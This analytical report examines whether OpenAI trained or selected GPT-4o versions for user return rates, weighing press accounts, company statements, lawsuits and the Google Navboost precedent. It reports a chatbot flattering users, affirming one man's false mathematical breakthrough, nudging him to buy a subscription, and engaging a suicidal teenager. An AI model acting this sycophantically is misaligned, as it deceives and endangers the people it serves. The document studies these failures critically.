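Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the fullest account of the release decision. With colleagues at The New York Times, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

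The employees describe selection among versions, and HH did well on return rate. But HH also led on preference, so OpenAI could have chosen it without considering return rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do report that daily and weekly return had become "an important measuring stick" by then, so return rate probably had some influence. They don't report how much more often HH's users returned, or how the other finalists did. The employees' description would fit a lead of a tenth of a percentage point or a lead of three points.

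OpenAI's account of the same test is compatible with theirs but vaguer, because it refers to "positive signals" from users without defining them. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI sums up the results by saying these users seemed to like the model, which suggests approval. The company hasn't confirmed that return rate favoured HH or that this influenced anyone.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the launch. A member told the Times that HH had felt off. The team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". This part of the story doesn't depend on anonymous employees, because OpenAI had already admitted that it launched the update despite expert testers' doubts. Six months before the Times article, Willison concluded from the company's May post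 that OpenAI had overruled the testers on the basis of A/B tests and automated evaluations.

The two accounts conflict on what the testers objected to. OpenAI said its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Perhaps nobody passed the discussion on as a formal objection, or OpenAI's post understated the warning. The channel's messages would show which happened, and whether anyone cited return rate in answer to the objection.

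HH's tendency to keep conversations going is weak evidence that something other than the new thumbs-up reward encouraged it. When Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, the assistant's replies contained about half as many follow-up questions. If thumbs-ups work like hearts, the new reward should have made HH less likely to prolong conversations. The tendency may instead have come from LUPO, the system prompt or the choice of a version that people returned to. But users may give thumbs-ups and hearts for different reasons.

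No account mentions an engagement requirement for release. OpenAI may still have had a rule against releasing a version that lowered users' return rate. HH would have met that rule, so its release can't show whether the rule existed.

### OpenAI's case for watching return visits

OpenAI's executives have consistently distinguished between time spent and retention. On the July podcast, Turley said that time spent is "very much not the thing we optimize for" but that the company does care about long-term retention. The August post makes the same distinction and says OpenAI tracks returns because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, used almost the same words when Hill and Valentino-DeVries asked about the company's aims. None of these statements rules out the use of return rate as a reward, a selection criterion or a gate.

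The reasoning behind them is sound up to a point, because being unhelpful can lengthen a session more easily than it can bring people back. But people can return to a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, the study shows heavy use is not a dependable sign that a person is doing well.

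HH is an even better counterexample to the idea that users return more often to better models. If the four employees are right, users in that test returned more often to HH, which OpenAI soon judged to be worse and withdrew.

Turley also told Heath in an August 2025 interview for The Verge, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that OpenAI has no particular incentive to maximize time in the product, because it gives ChatGPT away and earns money when people choose to subscribe. This is a good argument about session length, but OpenAI still has a reason to want people to return, since those who stop are unlikely to keep paying. The argument also depends on OpenAI earning its money from subscriptions. Turley didn't rule out advertising in that interview, and by December the company had an advertising project, which Altman delayed so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT.

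Turley also told Heath that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product. He was explaining why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after replacing it with GPT-5, even though overall usage looked healthy. The example shows that OpenAI doesn't always follow its usage metrics, but it is weaker evidence about April, when the company followed its A/B test results over its testers' objections.

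### The Code Orange memo

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to employees. The message linked to a memo with the goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the message Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and complained that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users.

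The memo is good evidence that OpenAI had a growth target and that Turley saw the model's personality as an obstacle to it. It isn't evidence of any of the three roles, because a target doesn't show how staff use the number in making a model. To show a role, the memo would need to include an instruction such as "add predicted return to the reward", "ship whichever candidate brings people back most" or "don't launch anything that lowers daily use". The Times mentions no such instruction.

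The target also counts users and doesn't measure how a given model affects them. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and half of them use it on a typical day, making 400 million daily users. OpenAI could raise that by 5%, or 20 million, by getting 52.5% of the same people to use it each day. It could also do so without changing how often anyone returns, by recruiting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits as the existing ones. When Heath asked Turley where ChatGPT's growth had come from, Turley credited about a third of it to improvements in the model, including its behaviour and personality, another third to features that combine research and product work, such as search, and the rest to removing obstacles such as the need to log in. These are an executive's rough estimates, but they suggest that the team had several ways to pursue a 5% rise.

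Turley sent the message almost six months after OpenAI released HH, so it can't show why the company released that version. It is more relevant to the models that followed. OpenAI was already letting users choose ChatGPT's personality, and Altman announced in mid-October that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The memo gives investigators a reason to ask Turley how the company chose its next versions.

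### How reliable the accounts are

The four employees behind the claim about HH's return rate may not be independent sources. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how each of them knew the A/B result. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong about it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is one in 10,000. If all four learned the result from the same summary, and that summary has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance is still one in ten.

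Many people at a software company can see the results of an A/B test, but far fewer know the weights in a reward. The Journal's sources were "people involved in model training", so they were better placed than most employees to describe the reward, and they described it in terms of preferences. Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to judge their motives or seniority, and readers can't tell whether the same people spoke to both newspapers. If they did, the agreement between the two reports would be weaker evidence.

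The lack of any report of a return-rate reward is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't use one. Suppose that, if OpenAI had used such a reward, there was a 50% chance that at least one of these sources would have revealed it. Without the reward, there would be nothing to reveal, so the lack of reports is twice as likely as it would be with the reward. This halves the odds that the reward existed. The 50% is a guess, and the chance would be lower if only a few engineers knew about the reward.

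The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the Times and other news organizations have asked a judge to penalize OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs. The lawsuit is a reason to examine the article's framing carefully, but not to dismiss its reporting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote OpenAI executives by name and include experts' praise for GPT-5's safety, and OpenAI's own post supports much of their account of the launch.

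OpenAI's admissions that it overruled its testers and had no test for sycophancy in its launch process deserve more trust than its reassurances, since a company has little reason to invent a mistake. Its explanation of what went wrong is less reliable. Listening too closely to users' ratings is a more sympathetic failing than choosing the version that brought people back, and the May post could have left out the second reason without saying anything false. By the time Wong defended return visits in November, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which gave it another reason to choose its words carefully.

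### How the claim changed in retelling

The Times article doesn't claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on return visits, but someone who read about it second-hand could easily think it did. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the article soon after it appeared and again in February 2026, using stronger wording each time.

| | The New York Times | The Decoder, first article | The Decoder, February 2026 |
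|---|---|---|---|
| Status of return rates | "an important measuring stick" | "the key success metrics" | "the decisive success metrics" |
| Why HH stood out | Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily | Users returned more often | Not mentioned |
| Why OpenAI released it | "performance metrics won out over vibes" | "to prioritize engagement metrics" | "engagement metrics took priority" |
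| Overall claim | OpenAI "turned a dial" that raised usage | OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates" | OpenAI "systematically optimized ChatGPT for maximum user retention" |

The most important change is in the second row, which leaves out that users preferred HH's responses. Return rate is then the only reason left for choosing HH, and "performance metrics" can only mean engagement. The February article also leaves out the A/B test. Its sentence about maximum retention comes directly after a description of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons, so readers will probably think retention was the reward that the training maximized, even though the original report was about choosing between finished versions.

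The second article's sentence about return rates also closely follows the wording of the first, which suggests that the site worked from its own earlier summary. The two articles and the original therefore count as one piece of evidence.

The Times article made this misreading easier. It opens with the image of a company turning a dial on its product, which could describe a reward weight, a release decision or a change to the prompt. It also quotes Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on the risks of "training chatbots to engage with people". In context, she is talking about Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology around 2020, not GPT-4o.

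Futurism changed the Journal's reporting in a similar way. In his December memo, Altman had asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Both the leaderboard and LUPO measure approval. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, by Tangermann, described the plan as "doubling down on user feedback to boost engagement". The article cites nothing further to show that a plan based on approval was a plan for engagement, though Altman may well have hoped that better-liked answers would increase usage.

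Company statements can also change when they are reported. The Tom's Guide article describes OpenAI as "moving away from traditional engagement metrics". Like the article's headline, this implies that OpenAI used to rely on such metrics, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its August post. The article also attributes to OpenAI the sentence "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT", which doesn't appear in the post on OpenAI's website. The sentence is a fair summary of the company's position, but anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its words should quote the original.

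### What has come out since

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision (OpenAI, 2026). The Journal reported that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, which is evidence of the model's effects but not of the reward used to train it. In September 2026 a court unsealed internal OpenAI and Microsoft documents, including some from Turley. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) describes messages about the threat that AI products pose to journalism, not about how OpenAI trains or selects its models.

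A June 2026 subpoena is more relevant. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served it on OpenAI, seeking records on subjects that include sycophancy and user retention. Those records could show whether staff connected the two when they chose HH, but the subpoena shows only what the attorneys general want to know.

A claim in the table below is "confirmed" if OpenAI has stated it publicly, "reported" if journalists attribute it to unnamed employees, and "unsupported" if the source offers no evidence. An unsupported claim may still be true. The first row is about approval feedback, and the next three are about engagement metrics.

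| Use of the data | OpenAI's statements | The New York Times | The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval feedback as a training reward | Confirmed: thumbs ratings | Reported: too much weight on exchanges users liked | Reported: LUPO, head-to-head preferences |
| Engagement metric as a training reward | Unsupported; the promise about "long-term user satisfaction" is ambiguous | Unsupported | Unsupported |
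| Engagement metric as a selection criterion | Confirmed that staff look at usage in A/B tests; unsupported that it decided the launch | Reported that HH's users returned more; its weight in the decision is unknown | Unsupported |
| Engagement metric as a release gate | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Company growth target (none of the three roles) | Confirmed that OpenAI tracks return visits | Reported: 5% more daily users by the end of 2025 | Unsupported |

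## What lawsuits add to the record

A plaintiff can question a company's staff under oath and force it to hand over documents, while reporters can learn only what employees choose to tell them. Lawsuits may therefore be the public's best chance of learning how OpenAI used engagement metrics to make GPT-4o. But the passages people usually quote from these cases come from complaints, which lawyers typically write before seeing any internal records.

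### From complaint to verdict

A US civil case begins with a complaint, the plaintiff's account of what the defendant did and why it was unlawful. The lawyer who signs it vouches only that its factual claims have some support, or probably will after discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Plaintiffs use the phrase "on information and belief" for claims they believe but don't know first-hand.

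A lawyer who had only a family's chat logs and some press coverage would probably allege that OpenAI maximized engagement whether or not it did, because the claim fits the chats and helps the case. The allegation itself is therefore very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, but any evidence the lawyer cites for it may be stronger.

A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a suit early on. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers such a request in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. At this stage the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so a ruling that the case may proceed isn't evidence that they are true. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal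 claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a narrower ruling, in which the judge decided only that a federal suit could go ahead despite its overlap with a similar suit in state court.

If the case survives, the defendant files an answer. California usually allows a general denial, which rejects every allegation in the complaint, true or false, so readers learn little about any one of them. Federal rules normally require the defendant to respond to each allegation, and treat most allegations it doesn't deny as admitted. An answer in federal court could reveal more. OpenAI might, for instance, admit comparing candidates by return rate but deny training on it.

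Discovery is the first stage that reliably produces new evidence. Before companies hand over sensitive documents, they usually ask for a protective order that limits who may read them. The plaintiffs' lawyers can then know for years how a company trained its model while the public doesn't. If the lawyers amend the complaint after discovery and replace a claim made "on information and belief" with a precise, partly blacked-out one, outsiders can still infer that they have probably found a document.

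Either side can then seek summary judgment, a decision without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. The documents and testimony both sides file at this stage often give the public its first look at internal records. A judge who refuses summary judgment has decided only that a jury could reasonably find for either side. *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Burnson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's challenge to OpenAI's restructuring got past this stage.

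At trial, witnesses testify under oath and the other side cross-examines them. But even a verdict may not settle whether a chatbot was trained for engagement. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A jury could find GPT-4o defective under either test without deciding whether OpenAI rewarded the model for return visits during training.

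### The engagement claims in three complaints

Plaintiffs in three lawsuits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Kristie Carrier's *Complaint* (2026) concerns the suicide of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer, in July 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed on 1 June 2026, accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and negligence, among other things.

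| Plaintiff | Claim | Source the plaintiff cites | Role it would support if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | GPT-4o favoured replies that prolonged conversations | Adam's chat logs | Training reward or selection criterion, but also causes that involve no engagement metric |
| Raine | OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm to maximize engagement | The Model Spec and earlier guidelines | None; this is a rule about behaviour |
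| Raine | OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's use at 3.7 hours a day | "User analytics", with no document named | None; this is measurement |
| Raine | Internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises | Internal reports, "on information and belief" | None; this is knowledge of harm |
| Carrier | OpenAI designed updates to be "maximally engaging" | OpenAI's release notes | None, unless OpenAI measured engagement and acted on it |
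| Carrier | OpenAI built features to lengthen sessions | Chat logs, product descriptions, press reports | Training reward or selection criterion, if OpenAI used session length to make or choose the model |
| Florida | OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked" | Chatbot behaviour and a newspaper's analysis of chats | None directly; the alleged gains in data and revenue are motives |

The chat logs are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. The Raines quote it telling Adam "I'm here if you want to talk more" after he asked about suicide methods, and they argue that OpenAI's engagement optimization is "evident" in such replies. But ordinary preference training can also produce warm offers to keep listening, so the logs don't show that OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for increasing usage.

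Evidence in a lawsuit can also postdate the harm. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence that the company designed it to flatter users and keep them talking. But the admission was about an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, 13 days after Adam died, so neither the thumbs-up reward added in that update nor the choice of HH can have affected him. The March version was also sycophantic and may be relevant, but the Raines would need the records for it and for earlier versions.

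The Raines also cite Altman's October 2025 post announcing that ChatGPT could again act like a friend to those who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". They present the post as proof that engagement remained the company's focus. Altman's literal claim is that higher usage was not the reason for the change, but such a claim from the chief executive of a company facing a lawsuit deserves limited weight.

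Carrier makes several of the same claims in nearly the same words. Different law firms wrote the two complaints, but in both, the passage on chat logs begins "OpenAI's engagement optimization is evident in GPT-4o's response patterns". Alice's conversations are independent evidence of how GPT-4o behaved, but the repeated claim isn't independent evidence of how it was designed. Carrier also claims that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", and cites the company's admission that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That admission shows poor foresight, but it doesn't show that OpenAI intended the result.

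One of Carrier's examples also doesn't fit the timeline. She describes an April update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and illustrates the model's tone at the end of that month with a reply Alice received on 21 April. OpenAI didn't begin releasing the update until 24 April, so the reply came from an earlier version of the model, though it may still have been sycophantic.

OpenAI has offered an explanation of the harmful replies that doesn't depend on engagement metrics. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might first suggest a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. The Raines call this explanation a distraction, because Adam's logs often contained no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, long conversations can't explain every failure, but that wouldn't show that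 an engagement metric caused the rest.

The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else on information and belief. But the complaint describes a more specific motive than the families' complaints do, alleging that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead more people to buy subscriptions. Conversations could then be valuable as data even when they bring in no money, which would count against Nick Turley's argument that OpenAI has no particular reason to maximize time in the product. Still, a motive, like a growth target, doesn't show how the company made or chose its models.

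The Florida Attorney General's complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations as evidence of ChatGPT's agreeableness. In those conversations, the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. The complaint also describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian man, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

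ChatGPT also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one. Daniel Paleka had suggested that A/B tests might favour a chatbot that promotes its maker's paid plan. This looks like an example, though a single recommendation could have many causes. OpenAI's test results would show whether versions that recommended subscriptions did better, and whether that affected which version the company released.

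### What the Model Spec changes can prove

The Raines base their most detailed argument about engagement on OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI listed self-harm among the types of content ChatGPT should refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, it published the first Model Spec. On mental-health topics, the assistant was now supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources where appropriate. It "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, although the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

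The Raines infer that "engagement became the primary directive". They can document the changes to the rules, but they have to infer the motive.

The first change may also have been smaller than the Raines allege. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a person who admits to suicidal thoughts isn't necessarily asking for such material. Alice's logs are evidence against their reading. Carrier reports that in March 2024, two months before the first Model Spec, Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. It suggested a crisis line, therapy, a safety plan and talking to someone she trusted, rather than refusing to discuss them.

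OpenAI might have written the new rule to lengthen conversations, but it could also have been trying to support people in distress, without thinking about usage. A flat refusal may leave someone in crisis feeling rejected, while a longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to direct them to help. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately stating that it isn't human and directing the user to a person or a crisis line. Their advice may suggest that the rule was unsafe, but it doesn't show why OpenAI adopted it.

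OpenAI's other rules make engagement a less convincing explanation. The company still required refusals for copyrighted material and weapons instructions, even though those refusals can also end conversations. A general wish for longer conversations doesn't explain why it relaxed the rule on self-harm in particular. The Raines use the same contrast to argue that OpenAI could have kept a firm rule on suicide. Their argument is stronger than the one about engagement because it doesn't depend on the company's motive.

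Adam's usage, which rose from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, doesn't settle the matter either. The instruction not to quit was already in place when he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so introducing it can't explain a rise that came months later. The February revision fits the timing better, but his distress was also deepening, and one person's history isn't enough to separate the two possible causes. Comparing many similar users under the old and new rules could show whether the revision increased usage.

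If a message showed a manager asking for the rule because refusals shortened sessions, it would prove an engagement motive, but not that OpenAI used a metric in any of the three roles. Following the Model Spec is one of OpenAI's reward signals, so training could teach the model to stay in a conversation because the rule required it, with no usage data in the reward. To show that an engagement metric influenced the model, the Raines would need further evidence, such as a test in which OpenAI compared usage under two versions of the rule and kept the one with longer sessions.

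### OpenAI's answer and public reply

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed any harm at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, noting that its terms forbid minors from using the service without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In a public statement, OpenAI said that the family had quoted his chats selectively and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal.

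The transcripts would show how typical the quoted replies were. Both sides could be right, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times in thousands of messages and still give dangerous answers in others. The transcripts wouldn't show what OpenAI rewarded in training.

OpenAI replied more directly to the engagement claim in a post in August 2025, on the day the Raines first sued. It repeated that it didn't judge success by time spent or clicks, which, as before, doesn't rule out the use of return rates. Its legal defences don't resolve the question either. If a court accepts that Adam's misuse caused his death, or that OpenAI had no duty to warn in the Florida State University case, OpenAI could win without anyone establishing how it used engagement metrics.

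### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. California uses this procedure to put similar cases from different counties before one judge. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs requested coordination in November 2025. They predicted "terabytes" of electronic discovery and testimony from numerous corporate witnesses, which was evidence they hoped to get rather than evidence they had. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces their motion with the caution that it is "a partisan presentation".

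Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted coordination for twelve cases in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. Coordination spares a defendant the same demands in a dozen separate proceedings, but it can delay plaintiffs whose cases are further along.

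Murphy also stayed the cases until a coordination judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or continue to challenge the complaints. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over discovery responses already in dispute, but if OpenAI refused to produce a document such as a reward configuration, the plaintiffs couldn't ask a judge to compel it. A lack of public evidence from those months is therefore almost no guide to what OpenAI's files contain.

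Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers said at a July hearing that the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August, by which time Microsoft was also a defendant, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. His order isn't a finding about ChatGPT.

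What lawsuits reveal about engagement metrics depends more on which records the lead lawyers request than on the number of suits. Chat logs from fifty families might not establish what the reward contained, but one request for the training configuration and A/B test results of each GPT-4o version could. If OpenAI produced those records, every plaintiff might be able to use them, but the lawyers have to ask for them specifically. Courts can order chat logs quickly. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand over a man's logs in a suit his former girlfriend had filed on 9 April. Those logs could help show what ChatGPT told him, but they don't contain the reward used to train it.

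### How evidence stays hidden or disappears

Under California's rules, judges must generally presume that court records are open and find an overriding interest before sealing them. The presumption doesn't cover documents filed only for a dispute over discovery. If OpenAI's reward configuration were filed only in a dispute over whether the company had to produce it, it could remain secret. If a plaintiff later used it to oppose summary judgment, OpenAI would have to justify keeping it sealed.

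Settlements can keep evidence from the public permanently. The defendant usually pays without admitting fault, and a protective order often requires the lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents when the case ends. In October 2024, the law firms behind the coordination request filed what they call the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company, naming the companion app Character.AI, its founders and Google. The companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. A settlement is weak evidence of fault, because a company may pay to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of documents unrelated to the claim.

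If a US company files for bankruptcy before discovery is complete, an automatic stay halts most lawsuits against it, including the plaintiffs' demands for its documents. The plaintiffs then have to seek payment through the bankruptcy court, where the main task is dividing up the company's assets. That may not require establishing how the company trained a chatbot. The stay exempts governments enforcing consumer protection and safety laws, so a state attorney general may be able to continue when private plaintiffs can't. Suits against other defendants, such as a business partner, can often continue too.

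Evidence can also disappear before anyone examines it. In the copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other news organizations asked a judge in July 2026 to penalize the company for deleting ChatGPT logs. Their claim is an accusation, and companies also delete chats for ordinary reasons, such as users' privacy. A federal judge has to decide whether the company had a duty to keep the data and whether other sources can replace it. The judge can tell a jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them.

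If OpenAI did delete chat logs improperly, an investigator might be unable to reconstruct the data behind a reward for replies, because the logs show what the model wrote and whether people replied. But the reward's settings and the results of A/B tests are separate records and may survive.

### Documents that surfaced in other cases

Some internal documents become public through lawsuits about something else. The best-known example is OpenAI's "super assistant" strategy paper for the first half of 2025, an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google that people often mistakenly call a leak. OpenAI wasn't a defendant, but its plans were relevant because AI products might compete with Google's search engine. Turley testified in the case.

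The paper is a court exhibit, so its source is known and a party can challenge its authenticity, whereas a leaked file may be incomplete, altered or impossible to trace. That makes the paper good evidence of what OpenAI planned. It describes turning ChatGPT into an assistant that knows its users and helps them with tasks throughout their lives. Such a product would probably bring people back often, but the published plan, like the Code Orange memo, isn't evidence of any of the three roles.

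The public copy is also heavily redacted. The redactions could hide a passage on usage targets or model testing, so not finding one in the visible text is weak evidence that the paper never had one.

The Florida Attorney General quotes diary entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that became evidence in the trial of Musk's suit, including one from 2017 in which he asked what would "take me to $1B". They are evidence of his financial ambitions seven years before GPT-4o, and the Attorney General uses them to argue that OpenAI put profit first. Carrier cites testimony from the same trial about Altman's honesty and missed safety reviews. The testimony is much stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because the witnesses spoke under oath, but it concerns the company's leadership and safety process. Neither the diary entries nor the testimony that the two plaintiffs quote shows whether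 anyone used an engagement metric to train or choose a model.

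## Ranking systems whose use of engagement data was settled by documents

The antitrust case in which OpenAI's strategy paper surfaced also settled a long-running debate about whether Google uses people's clicks to rank search results. Outsiders had relied mainly on how Google's search behaved and on the company's carefully worded statements, which are the kinds of evidence people now have about ChatGPT. Internal documents resolved similar questions about Facebook and TikTok. How much the public learned depended on the kind of document that came out.

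### Google search and Navboost

Google long played down clicks as a direct ranking signal, but acknowledged using them to evaluate experiments. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, it also denied for years that "pogosticking" mattered, which is when a user opens a result, quickly goes back to the list and tries another. A click records which result someone chose, not how much they use Google, so it isn't quite an engagement metric. But like a reply to a chatbot, it is behaviour a company can log without asking users for their opinion.

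Google said little about its use of clicks in search, and this was partly deliberate. In September 2023, a government lawyer asked Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, about one of his slides, in which he told employees not to discuss the subject. According to a reporter in the courtroom, Lehman said the company tried to avoid confirming that it used user data in ranking. The reporter thought the aim was to discourage website owners from manipulating the results.

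The clearest evidence on whether Google used clicks to rank search results came on 18 October 2023, when Kenneth Dintzer of the Justice Department cross-examined Pandu Nayak, the Google vice-president responsible for search quality. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak agreed that a system called Navboost "memorizes past clicks" for every query from the past 13 months. Until 2017 it used 18 months of queries. Nayak dated the system to around 2005 or earlier, so some version of it was running for most of the time that outsiders were arguing about whether Google used clicks.

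Nayak also testified that Google first retrieves tens of thousands of pages that match a query, then uses Navboost and other signals to cut these to several hundred. Machine-learning systems help rank the pages that remain. When Dintzer suggested that Navboost alone narrowed the results, Nayak replied that it was "certainly a factor, but it's not the only factor by any means". Many pages have no clicks, so Google has to judge them by other signals. The testimony established that clicks affect ranking, but not how much.

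In the same exchange, Nayak confirmed that Google used clicks to evaluate experiments, as it had always acknowledged. The company tested the move from 18 months of data to 13 before adopting it. In one test, evaluators compared two sets of results side by side. In another, Google mixed results from both versions into a single list and looked at which ones users clicked. Google's statements about experiments had been true, but they didn't cover the use of clicks in ranking. Similarly, OpenAI's acknowledgement that it looks at usage in A/B tests leaves open whether it trains its chatbots for engagement.

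Dintzer also asked whether Navboost was "trained on user data", and Nayak said it was. But Navboost is simpler than the word "trained" suggests. *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of a later call published by the U.S. Department of Justice, describes it as a lookup table of how often users in a given place, on a given type of device, click on a page after a particular query, so "training" it mostly means counting clicks. The word could be just as ambiguous in testimony about a chatbot, as the Codex team's diagnostic models show.

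The notes also distinguish between using clicks and trying to get more of them. According to the notes, Google avoids simply "predicting clicks" because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a better experience. For instance, an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it favoured links already at the top of the page, so an engineer had to correct for position. Google may therefore treat a click as evidence that a page is useful without treating clicks as its goal. This explanation deserves some caution, because Google's lawyers took part in the call and nobody was under oath.

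In May 2024, seven months after Nayak's testimony, an anonymous source gave Rand Fishkin, a search marketing expert, leaked internal Google documentation, which he described in a post for SparkToro (2024). The documentation lists more than 14,000 attributes, or data fields, that Google's systems may use. ProMarket compares them to a list of ingredients without the recipe. It also reports that Google confirmed the leak was authentic but warned that parts might be outdated or incomplete.

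Several fields in the leak concern clicks, including "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks". EMSC, a marketing agency, wrote that these seem to confirm that clicks and time spent on a page are important ranking factors. But the agency noted that the leak doesn't include ranking weights, and a field's name can't show that it is important, or even that Google still uses it. The leak did add detail by suggesting that Google sorts clicks into good and bad. Without the testimony, though, outsiders could have dismissed the fields as data for experiments.

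Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who spent years developing Navboost, likewise said that the leaked documents lack the "curves and thresholds" that turn raw data into a score, according to call notes the U.S. Department of Justice published as *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Kim also described a click signal that historically measured how long a user stayed on a page before going back to the results, which is hard to reconcile with Google's denials about pogosticking. The call was partly about how easily competitors could copy Google's ranking if a court made the company share its data, so Google had a reason to emphasise how much they could learn from its click data.

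*How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, a trade-press summary of the testimony, reports that it received little coverage at the time beyond what felt like a public relations piece. Its author found the transcript through a blog post published almost a month after Nayak testified. Evidence about a chatbot could similarly sit in a public court file before anyone recognises what it shows.

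### Facebook's point system

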